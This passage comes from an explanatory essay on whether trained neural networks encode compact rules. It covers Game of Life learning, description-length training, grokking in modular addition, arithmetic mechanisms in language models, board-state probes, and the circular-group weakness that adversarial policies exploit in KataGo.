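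Their network uses ReLU units, which output their total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Let N be the number of live neighbours, and let C be 1 if the square itself is alive and 0 if it is dead. One unit computes N + C − 2, and another computes N + C/10 − 3. The next unit subtracts ten times the second output from the first. For a dead square with three live neighbours, the first two outputs are 1 and 0, so the next unit outputs 1. With four live neighbours, they are 2 and 1, so the total is −8 and the unit outputs 0. A final unit turns this output into a clear yes or no.

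They then trained 64 networks of this shape from random weights, each on a million random boards of 32 × 32 squares. Only three learned the rule. More than half succeeded once the layers were three times as wide, which takes 85 weights by my count. To predict two steps ahead, 48 weights are enough in principle, but more than half the networks succeeded only once the layers were four times as wide. For three steps, the minimum is 71 weights, but fewer than half succeeded even when the layers were 24 times as wide and the network had nearly 25,000 weights.

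Success depended heavily on the starting weights. When a network had learned the rule, flipping the sign of one randomly chosen starting weight and training again from its starting weights led to failure about 20% of the time. Springer and Kenyon explain this with the lottery ticket hypothesis, which says that a large network succeeds because it contains a small one with lucky starting weights. Success also depended on the training data. With 35% of squares alive at the start, 14% of minimal networks succeeded, probably because such boards have many squares with two or three live neighbours. *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024), a later study of the same minimal design, reports no successes for three or more steps.

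*It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics* (Ahmed and Davis, 2026) attributes the difficulty to the ReLU. A live square survives with two or three live neighbours and dies with fewer or more, while a ReLU's output never falls as its input rises. Ahmed and Davis kept the minimal design and changed only the activation function. None of the 16 networks with ReLUs learned one step of the game, but 15 of 16 did when their units squared the input, with the same number of weights. When training could also adjust the shape of the activation function, all 128 networks succeeded, with either 34 or 29 trainable parameters.

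Almost all networks succeeded with a ReLU whose slope for negative inputs was trainable, so squaring is not the only activation function that works. The gap that Springer and Kenyon found for one step is therefore not inherent to learning with circuits. But Ahmed and Davis chose units to suit a rule they already knew, and they did not test predictions several steps ahead, where a network has to work out intermediate boards that it is never shown.

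### Rewarding short descriptions

Ordinary training rewards a network for fitting the data, but not for having a short description. One alternative is the minimum description length principle, which minimises the total number of bits needed to write down the network and then the data, given the network's predictions.

Suppose a network is trained on strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, where the symbol after each a is another a with probability 0.7 and a b with probability 0.3. If the longest training string has 20 a's, and only one string is that long, then no example has another a after the 20th. A network that predicts b with certainty at that point fits the data better than the true rule does, by log₂(1/0.3), or about 1.7 bits. But encoding this exception takes more bits than it saves, because the number 20 alone needs about five. Ordinary training therefore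 favors learning the exception, while minimizing description length favors leaving it out.

Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained small recurrent networks in this way. Because description length changes in jumps, they replaced gradient descent with an evolutionary search, which makes random changes and keeps the better networks. The networks learned addition, this language and several related ones, including equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. Many were small enough to prove correct on inputs of any length.

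A better search might not have helped, because the usual training objectives were at fault for the languages studied. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, found that a network that computes the correct solution for one simple language was not an optimum of these objectives. Penalizing large weights did not change this, nor did other common remedies such as stopping training early. The correct network was an optimum when the objective was description length. Abudy and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started training from perfect networks and found that the usual objectives moved these networks away from the perfect solution.

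Even with a better objective, the search may not find a short solution. The evolutionary method failed on Dyck-2, the language of correctly nested brackets of two kinds, and Abudy and colleagues attribute the failure to the search. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw and colleagues (2025) proved that suitable objectives exist for transformers. Minimising one of them compresses any dataset to within a constant number of bits of the best possible compression as the permitted computation grows. On a simple algorithmic task, their objective favoured a short solution that generalised, but standard optimisers did not find it when they started from random weights.

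### The same layers, many times

Two systems from 2025 attracted attention because they solved hard puzzles with very few weights. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Guan Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of the same name (HRM) with 27 million weights. It alternates between two small transformers, one of which updates its state several times for each update of the other. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaces the two transformers with a single two-layer network of about seven million weights, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM).

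TRM keeps a draft answer and a working state, both stored as sets of numbers. It updates the state several times from the puzzle, the draft and the state itself, then uses the state to improve the draft. In the standard setting, it runs a cycle of six state updates and one draft update three times. This passes the numbers through 42 layers, although the model stores only two. Training then compares the draft with the correct answer, and the next round starts from that draft.

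One test was Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard 9 × 9 Sudoku puzzles on which a standard solver has to undo an average of 22 wrong guesses each. A solution counts only if every square is right. After training on about 1,000 puzzles and reshuffled copies of them, HRM solved 55% of new ones and TRM solved 87%. When TRM reused its layers far fewer times, its score fell to about 74%. Reusing layers helped here, but every puzzle had 81 squares, so the experiment doesn't show that the network learned a rule for Sudoku of any size.

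The other main test was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver infers how one grid in each pair turns into the other and applies the same change to a new grid. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that HRM scored 40.3% and TRM 44.6% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, TRM scored 8%. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that this beat most language models of the time, though language models have since scored far higher on ARC-AGI-1.

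ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles it keeps secret. HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis*, a summary of the results. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes how ARC Prize removed parts of the system to find out where the score came from. An ordinary transformer of similar size did nearly as well as HRM's pair of modules. The outer loop, which feeds a draft answer back for another attempt, contributed much more, especially during training. Most of the performance came from training on the examples that come with the test puzzles.

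*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) finds that TRM reaches most of its accuracy after the first step of recursion. Combining the answers to many altered copies of each puzzle raised the score substantially. The trained network also depended completely on a learned label that identifies each puzzle. Training therefore puts much of the rule into the weights and the label beforehand, and the network does not work out a new puzzle's rule from the examples alone.

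Repetition therefore seems to matter more for training TRM on ARC than for answering afterwards. Sudoku is better evidence that a loop is useful. CompressARC, another small system, shows the role of training on each puzzle more clearly. It trains a network on one puzzle at a time to minimize description length, using no other data, and won third place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards. It solves about 20–34% of ARC-AGI-1 and 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Both scores are well below TRM's, but they show that gradient descent can benefit somewhat from a description-length objective on puzzles that weren't designed for that objective.

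### Positions and words the network has not seen in use

Marcus's copying example used a plain feedforward network that had never seen the last digit change. Zhou and colleagues ran a very similar test on a transformer, which read 20 digits, each 0 or 1, and had to answer yes only if all were 1. In training, the last five digits were always 1. In the test, a 0 could appear only among those five, and the transformer was right every time.

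The data fitted "no zeros among the first 15" just as well as "no zeros anywhere". But a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so checking all positions for a 0 is simpler for it than checking only some. Zhou and colleagues say the result does not hold for plain feedforward networks. Marcus was right about the network he described, and changing the architecture changed which of the two short rules the network tended to learn.

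Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a transformer with about 1.4 million weights on 100,000 small artificial languages. Each language came with a few examples of made-up words and their meanings, where "dax" might mean a red circle and another word might mean "do the previous thing three times". The network had to interpret new combinations of these words. The meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network could not store them in its weights and had to read them from the examples. In new languages, it combined words about as systematically as people did and made some of the same mistakes.

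This is strong evidence against the claim that a network can only associate the items it was trained on. A made-up word works here much like a variable, since the input supplies its value. Marcus can reply that symbolic grammars generated all 100,000 languages, so training repeatedly demonstrated the behaviour that the network was supposed to lack. Critics have also pointed out that behaving like a person does not imply having the same mechanism. But Marcus's argument was about what such networks can do, and a standard transformer did learn this behaviour.

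Lake and Baroni's method taught the network to use new words, but the rule for combining them did not carry over to longer sequences. On SCAN, a benchmark that requires translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, the network made almost no errors with familiar words in new combinations. But it got every case wrong when the correct sequence was longer than those in training.

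### Learners that write rules

In their 2015 paper *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum present Bayesian program learning, a system that learns a handwritten character by writing a short program for drawing it. The program specifies the number of strokes, the small pen movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke begins in relation to the others.

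In the main test, the system saw one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find another drawing of it among 20 characters from the same alphabet. It searched for programs that could have produced each drawing and chose the pair that matched best. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 13.5% for an ordinary convolutional network.

The system needed only one example of a new character because it already had a lot of information about writing. Its designers had built in the idea of strokes and the ways strokes can join. It had learned its library of pen movements from 20 drawings of each of 964 characters in 30 alphabets, using recordings of the pen's movement as well as the finished images. In 2017 Pranav Shyam and colleagues reported an error of 1.5% on the same kind of test with a recurrent neural network that was given only the pixels. Programs were therefore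 not the only method that needed few examples per character.

Inductive logic programming searches for logical rules that explain a set of examples. In *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2018), Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette used it to learn when one point in a graph can reach another. Like the rule for groups in Go, this rule has two clauses. Point x can reach y if x links directly to y, or if x links to some point z that can reach y. Unlike the 20-point transformers, these clauses work for a graph of any size.

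Their system found such rules by gradient descent. It gave every permitted clause a weight, applied all the clauses to the examples, and adjusted the weights to reduce the error. Gradient descent can thus learn a recursive rule when each weight it adjusts belongs to a whole clause.

The designers had also made the search small by telling the system to define the new relation with two clauses, allowing recursion, and limiting each clause to two conditions and a few variables. With three variables and two relations ("is linked to" and "reaches"), there are 18 possible conditions. These give 171 possible clauses, counting those that state the same condition twice, and 14,535 pairs of clauses. A computer could test them all. By the Occam bound, about 1,400 examples are enough to choose a pair that is at least 99% accurate, with 99% confidence.

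If the learner has to choose from ten relations instead of two, the number of pairs grows to about 8.4 million. It would grow much further if clauses could be longer, or if the learner had to discover from pictures what counts as a link. The transformers in the connectivity experiments had no list of possible clauses, so comparing the number of examples each kind of learner needed is not a fair way to compare circuits with programs.

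## What trained networks were found to encode

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it produces) to try to work out what it computes. This matters for Russell's fourth premise because test scores measure only a network's answers, and a network with one compact rule and a network with thousands of partial rules may both pass nearly every test.

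### Addition on a circle

The clearest compact rule found so far in a trained network is for modular addition, in which totals return to 0 on reaching a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, so that 100 + 30 gives 17. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible sums in training, and its roughly 227,000 weights were more than enough to memorize them.

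The trained network treats numbers as rotations:

1. *Turn each number into an angle.* For a frequency k, the number a becomes k × a/113 of a full turn. At k = 14, the number 100 becomes 1,400/113 turns, which leaves 44/113 of a turn once we drop the whole turns. The number 30 becomes 81/113. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
2. *Add the angles.* 44 and 81 make 125, or 12/113 of a turn after dropping a whole turn. The network gets there by multiplying sines and cosines, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching one for the sine.
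3. *Compare the total with every possible answer.* Each answer also has an angle, and its score is the cosine of the difference. The angle for 17 is 12/113 of a turn, so the difference is zero and the cosine is 1, the highest possible.
4. *Combine several frequencies.* At k = 14 alone, the wrong answers 9 and 25 would score 0.998. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores more than 2.6.

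Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the error, while removing everything else reduced it by 70%. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the output.

Writing down five frequencies takes fewer than 30 bits, compared with about 87,000 bits for a table of all the sums. But the network learns a separate position for each of the 113 numbers and must be retrained for a different modulus, whereas the program `(a+b)%n` works for every n.

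The network memorized the training sums before it learned this rule. It soon got all of them right but did badly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose abruptly to nearly 100%, a delayed jump called grokking. Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies the finished network used, so they could measure how much it had relied on them earlier. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorized answers without using these frequencies. From 1,400 to 9,400, it gradually came to rely on the circular rule, even for the training sums. The total of its squared weights fell steadily, but its error on new sums stayed high. From 9,400 to 14,000, that total fell sharply, the memorized answers disappeared, and the error on new sums suddenly dropped.

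So the rule was largely in place before the jump, which came when the network lost its memorized answers. The cause seems to be weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Without it or a similar constraint, the network did not generalize. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. The weights needed to memorize grow with the number of examples, while those needed for the rule do not. Vikrant Varma and colleagues used this account in 2023 to predict, correctly, that a network that has generalized will go back to memorizing if it continues training on a small enough dataset.

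Weight decay thus had roughly the same effect here as rewarding short descriptions would, although penalizing large weights did not help with the languages of a's and b's.

### A second way to add

A small change in design produces a different rule. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a transformer with fixed attention to add modulo 59. Without adjustable attention, the network has difficulty multiplying its two inputs, so it averages their positions on the circle instead. On a clock face, the pairs 11 and 1, 10 and 2, 8 and 4, and 7 and 5 all add up to 12, and the midpoint of each pair lies on the vertical line through the centre. Each of the other totals has its own line, so the network can find the total from the line nearest the midpoint. Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza algorithm, because the lines cut the disc into slices, and call the rotation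 method the Clock algorithm.

The Pizza algorithm fails for numbers that lie opposite each other. On the clock face, 3 and 9 add up to 12 while 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines cross. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. The network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are not on another. One circle gave 32.8% accuracy, and three gave 91.4%. So even this network combines several short, imperfect rules, each of which works for some pairs where another fails.

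Later work studied how training finds such rules. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the choice of frequencies to the random starting weights. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared several learning rules for addition modulo 31, and none produced a Pizza network by a measure from Zhong and colleagues. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) studied networks trained on so many wrong labels that they got only 0.4% of sums right. Idealized networks built from the patterns in their weights got 95.8% right. The researchers supplied the ideal form, so not all of that accuracy came from the original weights, but training had clearly found part of the rule. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that the existence of a circular solution does not explain why training finds it.

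### Arithmetic in language models

Those networks were trained only on modular addition. Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found a less tidy mechanism in them. They gave a model a problem such as 226 − 68, replaced one component's output with its output for a different problem, and measured how much the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, which has eight billion weights, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operation sign to the last position, and the middle and late layers then compute the answer. For each operation, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, roughly 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, were enough.

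Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One becomes active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or lies in a certain range. Suppose some neurons raise the scores of answers from 150 to 180 and others raise the scores of answers ending in 8. The answers 158, 168 and 178 then get both increases, and further neurons can raise the score of 158 above the other two. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and assigned 91% of the important neurons to a recognizable type. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems that fit the pattern fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points.

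Weights published from many stages of Pythia-6.9B's training show that the model already relied mainly on these heuristics at the earliest stage where it did arithmetic well. Nothing like grokking replaced them later. The errors of Llama3-8B also fit this account. When the model answered wrongly, it had enough relevant neurons, but their combined effect favored the right answer too weakly.

This study has two weaknesses as evidence for Russell. The researchers chose the types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people recognize, so they could have described one regular method as several heuristics. And Llama3-8B reads each number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, which makes the school method of column addition difficult. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer on numbers split into digits, and it handled the columns separately.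 It still made errors in rare sums where a carry has to pass through columns whose digits add up to 9. Only about one random sum in a thousand has digits adding up to 9 in all of three given columns, so training rarely corrects such errors.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a single sum, 36 + 59, through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They built a substitute for part of the model out of 30 million "features", units that often respond to one recognizable thing, and followed the connections between the active ones. Two paths run in parallel:

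1. *A rough path.* Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. *An exact path for the last digit.* Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate an entry in a memorized table of one-digit sums, which gives a sum ending in 5.
3. *The combination.* Of all the numbers that end in 5, the nearest to 92 is 95.

The rough path only has to come within five of the right answer. The exact path needs just 100 pairs of digits, whereas a table of all two-digit sums would have 10,000 entries. Together, the two paths form a method that differs from both the one taught in school and a complete lookup table.

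The table entries are there for much the same reason that Minsky and Papert's single unit could not detect connectedness. Suppose one unit adds up a score for each number and is active when the total passes a threshold. If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the totals for the second two pairs add up to the same amount as the totals for the first two. The unit therefore cannot detect "the sum is 5". One layer can detect particular pairs, and a later layer can group them.

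The table entry for 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a list of references, the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995, and the model used the same entry to get the final 5. When the researchers replaced it with the entry for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The model thus stores this piece of addition once and uses it in many places, as a program calls a subroutine.

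When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude said it had carried the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations but had to develop its own way of adding. A chatbot's description of its method is therefore poor evidence of the rule encoded in its weights.

### One mechanism or many

Other researchers describe arithmetic in language models as much more regular. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that models represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles like those in modular addition with a straight line for size. They argue that all three models they studied add with a version of the Clock algorithm. At some layers, a nine-parameter description of the activations fitted better than a standard 27-dimensional statistical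 summary.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B uses one addition mechanism for several tasks. Asked which month comes six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Its activations arrange the months in a circle of twelve, but it does not use that circle for the calculation. It adds on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which give the sum's remainder when divided by each period. For 6 + 8, these remainders are 0, 4 and 4. Many numbers have the same remainders, including 4, 14 and 24, so the model also needs information about the sum's size.

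*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, Goodfire's own account of this work, locates the mechanism in layer 18 and reports that the same neurons respond in similar ways to numbers, days and months. Changing the sum on these circles changed the month in the model's answer, but the researchers had to make the signal many times stronger than normal. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete".

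The two accounts may partly describe the same neurons. For example, a neuron might respond when the sum leaves a remainder of 4 after division by 10. Nikankin and colleagues see this as one heuristic among many, while Feucht and colleagues see it as part of a regular system of circles. Nikankin and colleagues reply that circles explain only some of the heuristics, and a feature for numbers within a certain range is hard to describe as a circle. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) concludes that researchers still have no unified explanation.

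The reuse matters more to Russell's argument than which label is right, because a pure lookup table would store the sum for August separately from the sum for 8. But all these studies concern small numbers that a model adds in a single pass. The 2026 study also used a 2024 model that is much smaller than today's leading ones. Even for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they say they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

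### Board games and streets

A network trained on a board game can be tested for whether it keeps track of the board. In Othello, players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over any opposing discs they trap in a line. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer on lists of moves from randomly generated games, without giving it the board. Nearly all its predicted moves were legal. They then trained a probe, a small second network that predicts the contents of each square from the transformer's activations. The probe was wrong on fewer than 2% of squares, compared with about a quarter when the transformer was untrained. When they altered the activations to represent a different board, the transformer's predicted moves changed accordingly.

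Simpler probes that only take weighted sums did much worse at first. Neel Nanda later found that they work well if the categories are "own disc" and "opponent's disc" instead of black and white. A probe may therefore fail just because the researcher chose the wrong categories. In 2024 Adam Karvonen obtained similar results for chess with a 50-million-weight transformer trained on game records. About 99.8% of its moves were legal, and a simple probe correctly identified what was on about 99% of the squares.

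A network can keep an accurate board without having a compact rule for updating it. Nikankin and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis that found many separate heuristics in the Othello network. Heuristics can be enough for such a small game. On an 8 × 8 board, a newly placed disc and another of the same colour can trap a line of opposing discs between them in only 1,036 ways, so a network has room for a separate detector for each. These detectors would be the grounded version of Othello's capture rule, and they would not work on a larger board.

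Keyon Vafa and colleagues designed a stricter test in 2024. A network that tracks positions should accept the same continuations after any two lists of moves that lead to the same position, and usually different continuations after lists that lead to different positions. The researchers applied the test to transformers trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. The networks almost always predicted legal turns, but the street maps implied by their predictions contained impossible streets. When the researchers forced unexpected detours at about 1% of turns, one network completed only about two thirds of its routes. A network trained on random walks through the city handled the detours far better. In Othello, too, training on random games gave better results than training on championship games. Since the architecture was the same, much of the difference must come from which situations the training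 data covered, as it did for the graphs with long chains.

### Orbits without Newton

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa et al., 2025) tests whether a network that predicts planetary orbits has learned the law behind them. Its method, the inductive bias probe, trains a network further on many small artificial datasets that are consistent with a supposed law, then examines how the network extends each dataset to new cases. A network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should tend to extend them in ways that fit Newton's laws.

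"What Has a Foundation Model Found?" (Vafa et al., 2025) describes a transformer with 109 million weights that was trained on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions and predicted new orbits almost perfectly. The transformer was then trained further to output the gravitational force on a planet, and symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, was applied to its outputs. Newton's formula is F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The search instead produced strange formulas that differed from one sample of planetary systems to the next.

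This is good evidence that accurate prediction does not guarantee a general law. It is weaker evidence of a patchwork, since one can predict an orbit without any idea of force. For a circular orbit recorded at equal intervals, with the sun at the origin, the next position is a fixed multiple of the current position minus the previous one:

p(t + 1) = 2 cos θ × p(t) − p(t − 1)

Here θ is the angle the planet covers in one interval, which can be calculated from earlier positions. This rule is as short as Newton's and doesn't involve mass. A planet's own mass also barely affects its path, so a network given only positions has little chance of learning the mass it needs to calculate the force.

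Ziming Liu and colleagues explored this alternative in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). Their transformers fitted ellipses, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton, when they had access to a long series of past positions, but represented forces when restricted to the most recent ones. As with Marcus's copying example, the network's design affected which short rule it learned.

### The same picture from different parts

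In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley criticize the common belief that networks' internal representations improve as the networks grow. Their fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that ordinary training tends to split a single piece of knowledge into disconnected copies and to mix things that should be separate.

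Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture. Such a network takes the coordinates of a point and returns its colour, so running it at every point produces the picture. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by selecting the ones they found interesting. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train other networks to draw the same pictures. Changing one weight in the bred network for a skull opens or closes the mouth, whereas changing single weights in the trained network distorts the skull in ways that don't correspond to its parts.

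These networks are too small, and their training too unusual, to tell us much about language models. The trained network learned from only one picture, and a single picture doesn't show that a jaw can move separately from the rest of a skull. People produced the bred network through a long series of choices among varied pictures. Ordinary training data contain many variations, which provide some of the information missing from the single picture. Some evidence from larger models also counts against the hypothesis. Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages is more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, and Llama uses the same addition mechanism for months and numbers.

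The comparison shows why correct outputs alone don't establish what a network encodes. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that two representations can agree on all the observed data and still respond differently when researchers change part of the network. Researchers can also test large models this way, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they changed 1995 to 1998.

### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

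Researchers have so far relied largely on judgement to decide whether an explanation of a network is short and complete. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues found a way to measure this. They trained one-layer transformers to pick the largest number in a list, then used explanations of how the networks worked to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy.

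The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. If we know that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it, much of the proof can check pairs of numbers instead of whole lists, and there are only 4,096 pairs. This shortcut would not work if the network were a lookup table with no pattern.

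*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how this method grades an explanation by how close the proven accuracy comes to the real accuracy and how little computation the proof takes. If an explanation misses part of what the network does, the proof must either check that part case by case or give a weaker guarantee. This makes the method stricter than tracing selected examples. Nikankin and colleagues, for instance, reported that their circuit accounted for 96% of the model's performance, but they measured this only on problems the model had answered correctly.

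Gross and colleagues found that better understanding gave shorter proofs. Their main obstacle was small deviations from the ideal rule that follow no pattern, which they call structureless errors. These could all push the answer in the same wrong direction, so a proof has to allow for that worst case or check them individually. A network can therefore follow a short rule closely and still have no short proof that it does. Gross and colleagues studied only toy networks, which lacked the kind of layer where Nikankin and colleagues found the heuristics.

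## Go programs and circular groups of stones

Russell's best-known example of a gap in what a network has learned comes from Go. The empty points next to a group of stones are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last one. Strong Go programs badly misjudge some groups that form a closed loop, and people who know this can beat them.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a reliable way to exploit this weakness. Russell co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support for his view, but many other people have since reproduced the main result.

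### What KataGo has to learn

The target was KataGo, an open-source program by David Wu that was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. KataGo trained this network by self-play, using the results of games against itself. To choose a move, the program searches through possible sequences of moves and runs the network on the resulting positions. Each step of this search is called a "visit", and more visits make the program stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits per move.

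KataGo's search uses ordinary code that applies the rules of Go exactly, so the program did not have to learn the rule of capture from examples. Other code counts liberties and includes the result in the network's input. Wu's 2019 paper on KataGo lists inputs that mark stones with one, two or three liberties, which means the network has to compute larger counts itself.

The network must learn to judge whether a group will survive if both sides play well from now on. In general, this is much harder to compute than which stones belong to a group. But in the positions that matter here, even people who have played for only a few months may see the right move.

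### The attack

Wang and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary had a much smaller network that started from random weights, and it trained only on its own moves. When it searched ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, though it could not see that network's weights. The adversary first played early, weak versions of KataGo that did not search. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers gave it a stronger opponent or let the opponent search more.

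The first adversary got KataGo to pass when passing ended the game in a loss. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues then added code that prevented such passes and trained a new adversary, which instead won by capturing loops of stones.

In a typical game, the adversary places a small group that appears to be dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones link into a ring. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside and then captures it. For much of this time KataGo could easily save the ring, for instance by capturing the stones inside. But its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses late, often one move before the capture.

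The adversary's results against KataGo without the extra code for passing were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits take over an hour per move even on high-end home hardware. More search can help. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions it had lost against an earlier adversary. But in five positions it had lost with a million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion. The code applies the capture rule exactly, but the system still errs because the capture lies several moves ahead and the network's poor estimates steer the search away from the moves that would reveal it.

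The adversary is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and on a public server it ranked at about beginner level. It beats KataGo only because it learned to exploit a particular weakness. Finding that weakness took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

People can use the same method. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each had 100,000 visits per move. He also won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based player on an online server, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread started by RobertJasiek, another player mentions a mid-level amateur who had reported exploiting the weakness two months earlier. Russell is therefore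 right that players far below professional level can beat these programs if they know the method.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it predicted their replies as if they were KataGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs. People have also used loops to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai. In RobertJasiek's thread, Wu writes that he tested several programs in 2020 or 2021, when the problem with loops first became known, and that all of them misjudged circular groups in the same way.

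### Wu's explanation

Wu traces the error to the way a convolutional network moves information around the board. In each layer, a point can receive information only from the points right next to it. To take account of a liberty at the far end of a group, the network must therefore pass the information along from point to point through dozens of layers. Wu thinks that training found a simple way to do this:

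1. *Start with each stone's own liberties.* The network notes the empty points directly beside each stone.
2. *Pass totals along the group.* If a stone has one liberty of its own and a total of three arrives from the east, the network passes a total of four on to the west. It does the same in the other directions.
3. *Add up what arrives.* Suppose the group is shaped like a tree, with branches but no loops. Information from each liberty can then reach a given stone by only one route, so the total comes out right.
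4. *Go round a loop.* In a ring, the total returns to where it started and the network adds the same liberties again. If 20 stones form a ring with four liberties, the total is four after one trip round and eight after two. The group then seems much safer than it is.

To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of where each liberty came from. For example, it could store at every stone a list of the different liberties found so far, so that a liberty that arrives twice appears only once. It takes nine bits to identify one of the board's 361 points, so a list of ten liberties takes 90 bits, whereas a running total of up to ten takes four. This method needs more storage but is feasible. Finding only which stones are connected is easier, because in the mark-spreading circuit described earlier, a second mark on the same point changes nothing.

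Wu gives two reasons why training would produce the simpler method. First, the layers do not share weights, so the network has to learn each step of the process separately. Second, large loops are rare. He estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain one that isn't already safe for some other reason, and says that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years. The simple method therefore works more than 99.9% of the time. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around a single empty point, are very common, but a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape.

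Although large loops are rare, KataGo may still have trained on many of them. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million games, so if 0.1% of those contained large loops, it would have seen about 57,000 such games. The true number may be much lower. But a person who knows what a liberty is needs no examples of loops, because the rule is the same for every shape.

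### Breaking the loop by one stone

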